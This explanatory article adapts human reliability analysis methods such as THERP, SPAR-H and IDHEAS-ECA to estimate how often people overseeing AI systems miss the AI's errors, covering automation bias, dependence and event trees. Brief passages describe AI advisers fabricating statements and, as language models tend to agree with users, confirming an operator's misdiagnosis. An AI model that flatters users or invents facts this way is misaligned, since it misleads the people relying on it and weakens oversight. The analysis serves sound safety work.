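# Performance shaping factors and the reliability of human oversight of AI

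## What are performance shaping factors, and how do they become an error probability?

In human oversight of AI, a person reviews, approves or overrides what an AI system proposes or does. The overseer may be a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked, an operator supervising an automated train, or an engineer approving a coding agent's commands. Regulators and developers often count on this person as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. How well the safeguard works depends on how often the overseer misses something. If an AI system proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 cases and the overseer misses one in ten of these proposals, one case in 10,000 ends in harm. If the overseer misses half of them, five cases in 10,000 do. An estimate of the miss rate would therefore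 help in deciding whether human review is enough or the system needs a further safeguard.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) grew out of work that engineers in dangerous industries have done on the same kind of problem since the 1950s. Its methods identify how people can fail at a safety task and estimate how likely each failure is. The analyst typically starts from an error rate for ordinary conditions and adjusts it for the conditions of the particular job, such as time pressure, stress and the quality of the displays. These conditions are the performance shaping factors (PSFs). The methods come from nuclear weapons work and nuclear power plants, so their numbers are based on people who assemble components or stand at control panels. None are based on people checking an AI system's output, which matters for any use of them in AI oversight.

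### Human error inside a risk model

In HRA, an error is any action or inaction that makes a system less safe, and the term does not imply blame. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) explains that analysts generally look for the causes of error in the situation rather than in the individual's shortcomings, which is why HRA relies so heavily on PSFs.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 illustrates this. A relief valve failed to close, much of the reactor's primary coolant escaped through it, and the core partly melted. Boring and Gertman (2016) list the human contributors in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The indicator light for the valve did not show its true position. The operators' training had not given them the overall knowledge of the plant that would have helped them interpret other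 cues, and they relied too heavily on a few indicators. An HRA analyst would classify the light under interface quality and the missing knowledge under training. The plant's owners could have changed both of these PSFs before anyone made a mistake.

HRA usually supplies the human part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures into the probability of an accident. The analyst lays out the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, and each node in a sequence either succeeds or fails. For a pump or a valve, the failure probability usually comes from engineering knowledge. Where a person has to act, the analyst enters a human failure event, and its probability is the human error probability (HEP). The HEP covers both failing to take the required action and taking a wrong one. The calculation above about the AI system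 and its overseer is in effect a PRA with two nodes.

Boring gives human error probabilities from 1 in 100,000 for highly reliable performance to 1.0 for certain failure, with skilled actions under ordinary conditions at around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. There is less agreement about which conditions an analyst should adjust for. One review that Boring cites counted 39 human reliability analysis methods. Some methods use a single performance shaping factor, such as available time, and others use as many as 50. A set of good practices from 2005 recommends considering at least 15.

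### Swain's technique

Much of the common framework goes back to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the human-factors specialist Alan Swain developed at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In early 1962, his colleague L. W. Rook described a method for evaluating human error in industrial production. Swain extended it to military operations, presented an early version at a Human Factors Society symposium that November, and published a monograph in 1963.

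*A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) laid out five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that bear on it, predicts an error rate for each operation, determines how those errors affect the system, and recommends changes. The analyst then recalculates, repeating the process until the human contribution to failure is acceptable. Swain acknowledged that nothing in the method was basically new. It was an ordinary reliability study applied to people instead of hardware.

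Predicting the error rates was the difficult part. Swain took many of his from a data store that J. W. Altman and colleagues had compiled at the American Institute for Research. For each feature of a piece of equipment, the store gave the probability that the feature would not cause an error. Reading a label, for instance, depends on the number of digits, the legibility and the size of the print. For a clear two-digit label in letters a fifth of an inch high, the probabilities of avoiding an error are 0.9998, 0.9999 and 0.9997. Their product is about 0.9994, so the label adds an error rate of about 6 in 10,000. For a potentially ambiguous label with six or seven digits, in letters an eighth of an inch high, the probabilities are 0.9991, 0.9997 and 0.9994, and the added error rate is about 18 in 10,000, three times as high for the same reader.

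The error rates in the store assumed reasonably well-designed equipment and people with adequate training and average motivation. For cases where this did not hold, Swain had rules of thumb that were effectively PSF multipliers. Sandia's specialists estimated that poor human engineering, meaning equipment that fits badly with human abilities, can often raise error rates tenfold or more, and that poor motivation and training ordinarily raise them by a factor of 5 at most.

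Through the 1960s Swain's group collected more data, mainly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 Swain met Jens Rasmussen of Risø National Laboratory to discuss nuclear power, and by 1975 Swain had applied THERP to power plants in WASH-1400, a large US study of reactor safety. Swain and H. E. Guttmann published the finished method in 1983, in a handbook for the NRC. Sixty years after the symposium, Boring noted in *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP* that researchers still benchmark newer methods against it.

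In the finished THERP, the analyst breaks the task into steps as small as reading a single meter or turning a single switch, and looks up a nominal HEP for each step in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts the nominal HEP for PSFs to get the basic HEP, and adjusts that for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely, to get the conditional HEP. The analyst places these values on an event tree, which feeds into the PRA.

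The handbook's treatment of stress illustrates the middle stage. For a skilled person working through a step-by-step task, Swain and Guttmann doubled the nominal HEP under a heavy task load and multiplied it by 5 under extreme stress. For a novice, the multipliers were 4 and 10. They also doubled the HEP when the task load was very low, because people with too little to do lose alertness. For diagnosis under extreme stress, they replaced the multipliers with fixed HEPs of 0.25 for a skilled person and 0.50 for a novice.

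### SPAR-H step by step

THERP takes a lot of work because every small step needs its own entry from the tables. In 2005 David Gertman, Harold Blackman and colleagues published a simplified descendant for the NRC, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H). It has two nominal HEPs, eight PSFs and a worksheet. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains to the NRC's risk analysts how to fill in the worksheet.

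The analyst first decides whether the human failure event involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis here covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting a confusing situation to deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action is the execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both by default and to justify leaving either one out, since people rarely act without some thought first.

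Next the analyst rates the eight PSFs. Each has a nominal level with a multiplier of 1, and the table gives the other levels for diagnosis.

| Factor | Levels that raise the HEP | Levels that lower the HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10. Inadequate: failure certain | Extra: 0.1. Expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | High: 2. Extreme: 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2. High: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
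| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor: 5. Incomplete: 20. Not available: 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Poor: 10. Missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5. Unfit: failure certain | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

The multipliers for action are mostly the same, but the one for low experience is lower (3) and the one for poor work processes is higher (5). According to Boring and Blackman, the developers took the multipliers from THERP where they could and used expert judgment for the rest.

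The analyst judges available time against the time the task requires, so an hour is barely adequate for a job that takes an hour. If operators merely feel rushed, the analyst counts that under stress. A little stress helps people stay focused and counts as nominal. Fitness for duty includes illness, fatigue, distraction and boredom. Whaley and colleagues note under this heading that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Work processes is a catch-all for supervision, communication, planning and safety culture.

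The analyst should rate a factor only if it drives performance in the case at hand and there is enough information to judge it. Everything else stays at 1. A missing procedure has a multiplier of 50, for example, but only where its absence materially affects the chance of error. Whaley and colleagues are just as strict about credit. Modern control-room procedures are usually symptom-oriented, meaning that operators can keep the plant safe without knowing exactly what has gone wrong, and an analyst may be tempted to take the lower multiplier every time. They reserve it for cases where the procedures clearly make a hard diagnosis quick. (They describe the credit as a factor of 10, although the multiplier on the 2005 worksheet is 0.5.)

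They also warn repeatedly against counting one influence twice. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst might rate complexity as high and then, for the same reason, rate the available time as barely adequate. That would multiply the HEP by 50 when the underlying cause justifies a factor of 5 or 10. Marking both is correct only if each is a separate problem.

The analyst then multiplies each nominal HEP by the multipliers for the factors that apply. Suppose an operator has to work out which of several systems has failed and then close a valve. Stress is high and the diagnosis is highly complex, but closing the valve is simple. The diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10, and the action HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Their sum is about 0.10, or one failure in ten, and nearly all of it comes from the diagnosis. (Strictly, the analyst should also subtract the product of the two, which matters only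 when the values are large.) If an earlier failure could make this one more likely, the analyst then adjusts for dependence.

### When the multiplication goes too far

Multiplying eight factors can produce implausible numbers at both ends of the scale. For an obvious diagnosis with expansive time and a highly experienced operator, the result is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 in a million. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for any single HEP. They note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who puts an operator's chance of error that low has left out something about as likely as the error itself. The lower the estimate, the more of these unlikely causes the analyst would have to include.

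At the other end the product can exceed 1, which no probability can do. Gertman and colleagues dealt with this through an adjustment formula. Where N is the nominal HEP and C is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

The analyst applies the formula when three or more factors on the worksheet are negative, meaning worse than nominal. The first example in the 2005 report is a diagnosis with C = 400. Plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 400 = 4.0, while the formula gives 4.0 / 4.99, or about 0.80. The report prints 0.81, and the example's multipliers do not match the report's own worksheet. One combination that matches the worksheet and also gives C = 400 is barely adequate time (10), low experience (10), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2).

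The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. An HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99 in favor of failure. Multiplying these odds by 400 gives 400 to 99, which is a probability of 400/499, or 0.80. However large the odds become, the probability stays below 1. While the HEP stays small, the two methods give nearly the same result. A single factor of 2 raises an HEP of 0.01 to 0.02 by plain multiplication and to 0.0198 by the formula.

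Switching between the two calculations can make a worse situation appear safer. For example, a diagnosis with barely adequate time and a poor interface has two negative factors, each with a multiplier of 10. With only two, the analyst calculates 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.0, which means certain failure. Adding high stress, with a multiplier of 2, brings the number of negative factors to three, so the formula applies with C = 200. The HEP then falls to 0.67, which raises the operator's calculated chance of success from zero to about one in three.

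Whaley and colleagues instead say that the analyst uses the formula when the product would exceed 1, however many factors there are. Ordinary cases with three mild factors are then unaffected, but adding a factor that should make error more likely can still lower the result. Two factors of 10 give exactly 1.0, and adding a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.67.

Using the formula every time would fix this. The two factors of 10 would then give an HEP of 0.50, and the added stress would raise it to 0.67, as it should. But some estimates that analysts now get by plain multiplication would be lower. With no procedure available and everything else nominal, the HEP would be 0.34 instead of 0.50. For someone who only wants to know which of two jobs is riskier, switching between multiplication and the formula is a more serious defect than these lower estimates, because it can put the jobs in the wrong order.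 This would apply to AI oversight too, if an overseer is short of time, working with a poor interface and under stress all at once.

### The same conditions in other methods

Gertman and colleagues compared their multipliers with those of older methods, including THERP, HEART and CREAM. In HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), Jeremy Williams's method from the 1980s, the analyst picks a generic type of task and scales up its error rate for each unfavorable condition. CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), Erik Hollnagel's 1998 method, puts more emphasis on the kind of thinking a task involves.

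The methods use fairly similar multipliers for shortage of time. SPAR-H uses 10 for barely adequate time, HEART uses at most 11, and CREAM uses 5 for continuously inadequate time. For THERP, Swain and Guttmann used a curve instead of a multiplier. It gives the chance that a control-room crew has failed to diagnose an abnormal event as 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. Each extra ten minutes on this steep part of the curve lowers the HEP by a factor of 10.

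Estimates of the effect of stress vary between methods. Extreme stress has a multiplier of 5 in SPAR-H, the same as in THERP for a skilled person on a step-by-step task, but the largest multiplier for emotional stress in HEART is 1.3. Estimates for inexperience also vary. The multiplier is 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action in SPAR-H, at most 3 in HEART, and 2 to 5 in CREAM depending on the mental function involved. Under stress, a novice's HEP in THERP is generally twice a skilled person's.

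Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because each method's multipliers are meant for its own nominal HEPs. HEART assigns a nominal HEP of 0.55 to a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. That figure already includes much of what a SPAR-H analyst would enter as low experience and short time. Applying HEART's 1.3 multiplier for stress to SPAR-H's nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis would therefore give an estimate that neither method supports.

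## What happens when the task is checking an AI?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August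 2, 2028, respectively.

Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a provider could meet the article's design requirements without knowing how many of the AI's errors the overseer will catch. To estimate that number, an analyst could begin by applying the existing HRA methods unchanged.

### Fitting the AI into the existing factors

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider how human reliability analysis could account for AI in industries where a major accident is possible. They draw on interviews and their own experience of risk analysis, and have no measurements of overseers. They note that most methods already have a place for software, which SPAR-H puts under ergonomics and interface. An analyst could also count the AI under complexity, or under training if the question is whether operators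 know how to work with it. If the AI came to seem more like a person than a tool, it could go under teamwork, which is a separate factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry. They thought this last option sounded like science fiction, but it seems less far-fetched for a coding agent that writes a change and waits for a person to approve it.

Even the interface factor, the most obvious one to apply, can be rated in very different ways. An analyst who looks at an accurate, well-presented AI system over a typical month would probably rate the interface as good, which halves the nominal HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.005. But the overseer's HEP matters only when the AI is wrong, and in those cases its output is misleading. SPAR-H multiplies the nominal HEP by 50 for a missing or misleading interface, which gives 0.50, or 100 times the first estimate for the same software. The second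 rating is better suited to a risk model, since an overseer who approves a correct proposal has not prevented anything.

Quantification is the first of the three challenges that Skogstad and colleagues describe. The developers of the existing methods set the values without AI in mind. Analysts also cannot reliably predict how a model with billions of parameters will behave, so they may miss new types of error. If the system keeps learning in use, any analysis of it soon becomes outdated. Analyzing a past accident is much easier, because the analyst knows what the AI did.

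### Drifting out of the loop

The second challenge is that AI changes the human's job. Skogstad and colleagues expect that people in hazardous industries will stay in the decision loop for some time, either deciding every case or stepping in for exceptions. They worry that as the AI improves, these people will rely on it too much and lose skill, confidence and motivation. They may then fail to notice the AI's errors or to step in when they should. Skogstad and colleagues describe the resulting job as almost entirely boring, with rare moments when the person doesn't realize they should have taken control. A person can thus remain formally in the loop but stop overseeing the AI in practice, without anyone having decided this.

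A static method like SPAR-H handles gradual change badly. The analyst can rate boredom under fitness for duty, where degraded fitness has a multiplier of 5, but the rating describes one moment. In the drift that Skogstad and colleagues describe, trust and reaction times gradually increase, and the person becomes less likely to take over. An error probability estimated in the first month could therefore be far too low by the third year. They warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who almost never have to act.

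Automation can also add work. Skogstad and colleagues cite Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River. He said that after a last-minute runway change, pilots now have to reset several systems, even though a skilled pilot could have worked things out faster without them.

The third challenge is indirect effects. Users may expect abilities that the AI does not have, and they have to keep relearning the system as it changes. A profession can also lose status. Sullenberger felt that airline pilots had gone from one step below an astronaut to one step above a bus driver. Analysts would have to find such effects through interviews and observation, and the existing factors are little help in quantifying the findings.

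### What THERP says about checkers

The older methods do cover checking another person's work, which resembles the overseer's job. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP handbook, estimates how often a checker in a nuclear plant misses an error.

| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
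| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on, with measurements or similar activities | 0.01 |

The uncertainty is large, with a range of 0.05 to 0.5 for a routine check with a checklist. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors did worst when at most 1% of items were defective, when they inspected passively, and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. Someone who approves the output of a good AI system may well face all of these conditions, so 0.10 is probably too optimistic for that job.

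The estimates also assume that the checker can see the error without interpreting anything. That is reasonable for a valve in the wrong position, but much less so for a subtle flaw in code or a medical summary that leaves out an important drug interaction.

Swain and Guttmann attributed many of the misses to expectation. A checker who believes that the operator is reliable does not expect an error and often misses one in plain view. The effect can reverse with a novice, because the checker takes extra care. Their most extreme case is a supervisor who tells an operator to restore a valve. Operators fail to carry out a single specific instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom check. When an operator does forget, Swain and Guttmann estimated a 0.90 chance that the supervisor wrongly believes the job was done. They recommended giving the supervisor no credit in the calculation.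 If overseers respond to AI in the same way, they will check it less as it becomes more reliable.

How the checker works through a list also matters. For checklist inspections, Swain and Guttmann estimated a 0.01 chance of missing a wrong item if the inspector ticks each item while looking at it, and 0.1 if the inspector looks at several items and then ticks them all. They assumed people would take this shortcut half the time, and some reviewers of the draft thought even that was too optimistic. An overseer who scrolls through 20 AI proposals and then approves them together takes much the same shortcut.

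Swain and Guttmann told analysts to assume high dependence between the members of a two-person team in which one does the work and the other reads the procedure and checks. By their formula, high dependence means a miss rate of at least 0.50. An AI and its reviewer could reasonably count as either a routine check or a team of this kind, and the miss rate for the team is at least five times as high.

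### When one error leads to the next

THERP and SPAR-H both have five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. In SPAR-H the analyst chooses the level by asking whether the two failures involve the same crew, are close in time, happen in the same location, and have additional cues between them.

These criteria stand in for a person's state of mind. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence between human failure events arises when people misunderstand a situation and keep acting on that misunderstanding. A misdiagnosis makes the next error more likely until new information makes the operator think again, but a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, does not if the operator still understands what is happening.

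Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant during a shutdown. In the risk model, the operators might fail to recognize the leak and then fail to inject more water. But as the coolant level falls, the pumps begin to cavitate (vapor bubbles form in them) and alarms sound, which is enough to make the operators reconsider. Whaley and Kelly therefore set the dependence between the two failures to zero. An overseer of an AI may get no such alarm, and if the only evidence on the screen is the AI's own account of its proposal, nothing there will correct a wrong impression.

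Dependence is more common between small steps than between larger tasks. In THERP, which analyzes small steps such as turning switches, the analyst assumes dependence and has to justify leaving it out. For the larger human failure events in SPAR-H, Whaley and Kelly treat dependence as the exception, and the conference paper *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* also advises analysts not to expect it often. Approving an AI's proposal moments after it appears, on the same screen, is closer to the small steps in THERP.

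SPAR-H also has a rule for checkers. The analyst assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for any further checker, but the rule sets no minimum for the first. Whaley and colleagues restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could affect the check. Dependence is likely, for instance, when the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. A single person reviewing an AI's proposal counts as the first checker, so the analyst has to choose the level of dependence from the general criteria.

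### An illustrative example

Suppose a coding agent proposes a harmful change to some software, and a reviewer has to approve or reject it. The reviewer has barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), and the change is moderately complex (2). The deadline and the complexity are separate problems, so both can be counted. All other factors are nominal. The reviewer's HEP for diagnosis is then 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20. This leaves out errors in clicking the button, which would add very little.

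P is the chance that the reviewer misses the problem if the agent's error has no influence on the reviewer's judgment. The table gives the formula for each level of dependence, with results for P = 0.20 and P = 0.01. The second value is the nominal HEP if the reviewer has enough time and the change is simple.

| Dependence | Formula | HEP under poor conditions (P = 0.20) | HEP under nominal conditions (P = 0.01) |
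|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average. Under high dependence, the reviewer in effect follows the agent half the time and makes a separate judgment the other half, so the HEP is ½ × 1 + ½ × P. Under moderate dependence, the reviewer in effect follows the agent one time in seven, and under low dependence, one time in 20.

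Better conditions reduce P by a factor of 20, but under high dependence the HEP only falls from 0.60 to 0.505. If the agent proposes a harmful change once in every 1,000 cases, the number that end in harm falls from six in 10,000 to about five. Under moderate dependence the HEP roughly halves. Making the reviewer less dependent on the agent can reduce the HEP more. With the same short deadline and complexity, going from high to low dependence reduces it from 0.60 to 0.24. Whaley and Kelly's account suggests that lower dependence would require information that can change the reviewer's mind, such as the result of a test that the agent did not write.

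The warning against counting one cause twice also applies to dependence. Whaley and Kelly say that dependence needs no correction where the performance shaping factors already cover its cause. Time pressure can make a reviewer rely on the agent, but the example already includes a multiplier for short time, so the high dependence has to come from something else, such as the reviewer accepting the agent's explanation of the change. Likewise, an analyst who has already multiplied by 50 for misleading output needs no further correction for dependence caused by that output. The multiplier gives 0.50, which is close to the table's 0.505 only by coincidence. Applying both corrections would give 0.75.

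Adding a second reviewer, as Article 14 generally requires for remote biometric identification, also helps less than it might appear to. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and are fully independent, both miss the same error one time in 100. But Swain and Guttmann told analysts to assume high dependence between people who check the same work, and they gave no credit for a third checker. Under high dependence, if the first reviewer misses an error, the second misses it with a probability of 0.55, so both miss it about 5.5 times in 100. Having the reviewers work separately, as Article 14 requires, should reduce the dependence but may not remove it. Whaley and Kelly note that an organization's culture can give different crews the same mistaken view.

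### From human errors to AI errors

Swain and Guttmann devised the formulas for successive human failures. Using them for an AI's error followed by a human check assumes that they also hold when the first failure is not human. The NRC's newer dependence model, published in 2021 as part of a general method called IDHEAS-G, also starts from the failure of a first human action.

The formulas may not carry over exactly. Some AI errors are so odd that a reviewer would spot them at once, while others come with a convincing explanation, so one level of dependence may not fit all of a single system's errors. The formulas also never give an HEP below P, but a reviewer who distrusts the AI might check more carefully than usual, as Swain and Guttmann's checkers do with a novice.

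The figure of 0.60 is therefore not a prediction about code reviewers. But the reason better conditions help so little does not depend on the exact fractions. If reviewers simply follow the AI in some share of the cases where it is wrong, they will miss at least that share of its errors. More time or a simpler task will reduce their misses below that share only if it also makes them less likely to follow the AI.

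## What do the proposals for AI add to the methods?

The calculations described so far used existing HRA methods unchanged and fitted the AI into them. Several researchers have proposed adding elements specifically for AI, and nearly all of them work on nuclear power or transport. The broadest scheme is on the Nuclear AI Wiki, which draws on six reports that Michael Hildebrandt of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology wrote in 2026. The scheme covers control-room operators who get advice from a large language model but make the decisions themselves. For the fifth report, Hildebrandt applied SPAR-H and two other methods, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA, to control-room scenarios. According to the summary in the wiki's *Report 5*, analysts would have to extend all three methods to model an operator working with an AI.

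### New factors and new failures

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* adds four factors to the standard eight. AI system reliability is the probability that the advice is correct for the type of task. Trust calibration is how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. Communication quality is how clear the AI's output is. Specificity is whether the AI recommends a particular action or only makes a general observation. Hildebrandt considers wrong advice more dangerous when it is specific, because operators are more inclined to follow it. He gives no validated multipliers for the four factors because nobody has the data to set them.

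The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* also adds three new human failure events: the operator may follow wrong advice, override right advice, or accept a fabricated statement as fact. The third event overlaps with the first. If the AI recommends closing the wrong valve because it invented a pressure reading, and the operator closes that valve, an analyst who enters both events counts one failure twice. A separate entry for the third event makes sense when the recommendation is sound but the operator forms a false belief, for instance that a backup pump is running, and acts on it later.

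### The four-way event tree

In an ordinary event tree, the operator either responds correctly or does not. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* splits each decision that involves AI advice into four paths, according to whether the advice is right and whether the operator follows it. Let q be the probability that the AI is wrong, f the probability that the operator follows wrong advice, and r the probability that the operator overrides right advice. The probability of failure is then:

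q × f + (1 − q) × r

The table compares two cases with made-up numbers. In the first, q = 0.05, f = 0.6 and r = 0.02. In the second, the plant has installed a better AI and the operator has come to trust it more, so q = 0.01 and f = 0.9, while r is unchanged.

| Path | Outcome | First case | Better AI, more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, operator follows | Success | 0.931 | 0.970 |
| AI right, operator overrides | Failure | 0.019 | 0.020 |
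| AI wrong, operator follows | Failure | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| AI wrong, operator overrides | Success | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Total probability of failure | | 0.049 | 0.029 |

The new arrangement is safer overall, but its more trusting operator catches 10% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. This matters most if the AI is less reliable than the analyst assumed. In an unusual accident where either AI would be wrong one time in five, the new arrangement does worse, with a failure probability of 0.196 compared with 0.136 for the old one.

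Hildebrandt's preliminary analysis found that AI reliability and automation bias dominate the uncertainty in the results, but this depends on the values. In the second case, more than two thirds of the failures come from operators who override correct advice. Halving f would reduce the total by about 0.005, while halving r would reduce it by about 0.010. An analyst who studied only AI reliability and automation bias would miss the larger improvement.

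The tree also simplifies what happens after an override. The formula counts rejecting wrong advice as a success, even if the operator then chooses a different wrong action.

Because nobody has measured these probabilities in a control room, Hildebrandt suggests testing whether the AI still helps under pessimistic values. Suppose an operator without AI would fail one time in ten, which is the SPAR-H estimate for a diagnosis with barely adequate time. With the first set of values, the total failure probability with AI is 0.049, so the AI passes easily. With q = 0.10 and f = 0.9, the total is 0.108, and the analyst could not claim a benefit.

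### Probabilities and conditions

AI reliability enters the tree as q, the probability of an event, so calling it a PSF confuses that probability with a condition of the operator's work. Automation bias has the same problem, because Hildebrandt also calls it a PSF but defines it as the probability that the operator follows the advice without evaluating it independently, a definition close to that of f.

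An analyst who gave a good AI a multiplier below 1 in SPAR-H would repeat the mistake of rating its interface as good, because the HEP would go down when f should probably go up. An analyst who had already used q in the event tree would also count the AI's reliability twice.

Trust, clarity and specificity are PSFs in the usual sense, but a single multiplier does not suit them either. Too much trust makes an operator more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to override right advice. Specific advice probably has both effects too. An analyst would need separate HEPs for f and r, each with its own multipliers.

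### Extending SPAR-H

SPAR-H is, in principle, the easiest of the three methods to extend. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* adds two more multipliers, AI reliability and trust calibration. Hildebrandt sees the main obstacle in the method's treatment of dependence, which does not account for advice that arrives between two human actions.

An operator who misdiagnoses a leak might then ask an AI what to do. Correct advice could make the operator reconsider, while wrong advice would confirm the mistake. Suppose the operator's next action fails 10% of the time if the advice is correct and 90% of the time if it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the action fails 14% of the time overall. But language models tend to agree with their users, so the AI may well give worse advice after hearing the misdiagnosis. If it is then wrong half the time, the overall failure rate rises to 50%. In SPAR-H,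 the analyst picks one level of dependence for the two human actions and has nowhere to enter this change in the AI's error rate.

Hildebrandt also argues that the right level of dependence between a human and an AI is somewhere between zero and complete, and therefore calls for new models. This argument is weaker, since SPAR-H already has three levels in between. An analyst can also avoid much of the problem by splitting the event tree on whether the AI's advice is right. Each branch then needs its own HEP, which is hard to estimate.

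### Does the "teamwork" function fit?

Hildebrandt favors extending IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method that the NRC's staff published in 2022. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the analyst breaks a task down into as many as five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Twenty performance-influencing factors (the method's name for PSFs) determine how likely each function is to fail.

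The Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* assigns AI-related failures to four of these functions. Operators who have seen too many useless alerts may miss a real one, which is a failure of detection. Misjudging what the AI knows or what mode it is in is a failure of understanding. Automation bias is a failure of decisionmaking. Teamwork fails when an operator who disagrees with the AI accepts or dismisses its advice instead of investigating. According to the wiki, the teamwork function makes IDHEAS-ECA the most natural choice for human-AI teams because it already covers interaction within a crew.

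IDHEAS-ECA has no such function. Interteam coordination covers only dealings between separate teams of people, such as the control-room crew and operators elsewhere in the plant. The NRC explicitly excludes interaction within a team and assigns it, along with peer checking, to the other four functions. An AI that advises an operator at the desk would therefore fall under those four, and an unresolved disagreement would most naturally count as a failure of understanding or decisionmaking. The method does include "teamwork and organizational factors", but as one of its 20 influencing factors.

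The wiki also gives the wrong report number for IDHEAS-ECA, which is NUREG-2256. It cites NUREG-2199, *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), which describes a related method for trained crews handling disturbances while the reactor is at power.

Hildebrandt had seen the teamwork mistake before, in *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025). In that study, the language model Claude Opus 4.1 carried out an IDHEAS-ECA analysis, and two of the method's developers reviewed it. The model consistently wrote "teamwork", which the reviewers corrected to "interteam coordination". They added that the accident, a ruptured steam generator tube, typically requires no such coordination. By July 2026, Hildebrandt had both the term and the report number right in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported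 Human Reliability Analysis* (2026).

Hildebrandt's other reason for preferring IDHEAS-ECA is stronger. Unlike SPAR-H, the method separates how a person fails from the conditions that make the failure likely, so an analyst can record automation bias as the failure and the AI's past reliability as one of its causes.

### Looking for the dangerous cases first

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) is more useful for finding dangerous situations than for quantifying them. The analyst looks for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions, procedures and human factors that make an unsafe action seem correct. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* points out that AI advice can create such a context. The operator sees a confident recommendation with detailed reasoning, but the reasoning may be invented or may only repeat the operator's own first guess.

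The analyst would ask what plant conditions could lead the AI to give wrong advice, how that advice would fit with what the operator expects, and what would make the operator accept it. These questions address a weakness of the event tree, which uses averages over many situations for q and f. An AI that is wrong only 1% of the time may be wrong in the very accidents where its advice looks most convincing.

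The Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the operator could fail in them, and then SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. The first two steps make sense, but the third uses a method that, according to the wiki, cannot represent the AI's advice, even though IDHEAS-ECA can calculate HEPs itself.

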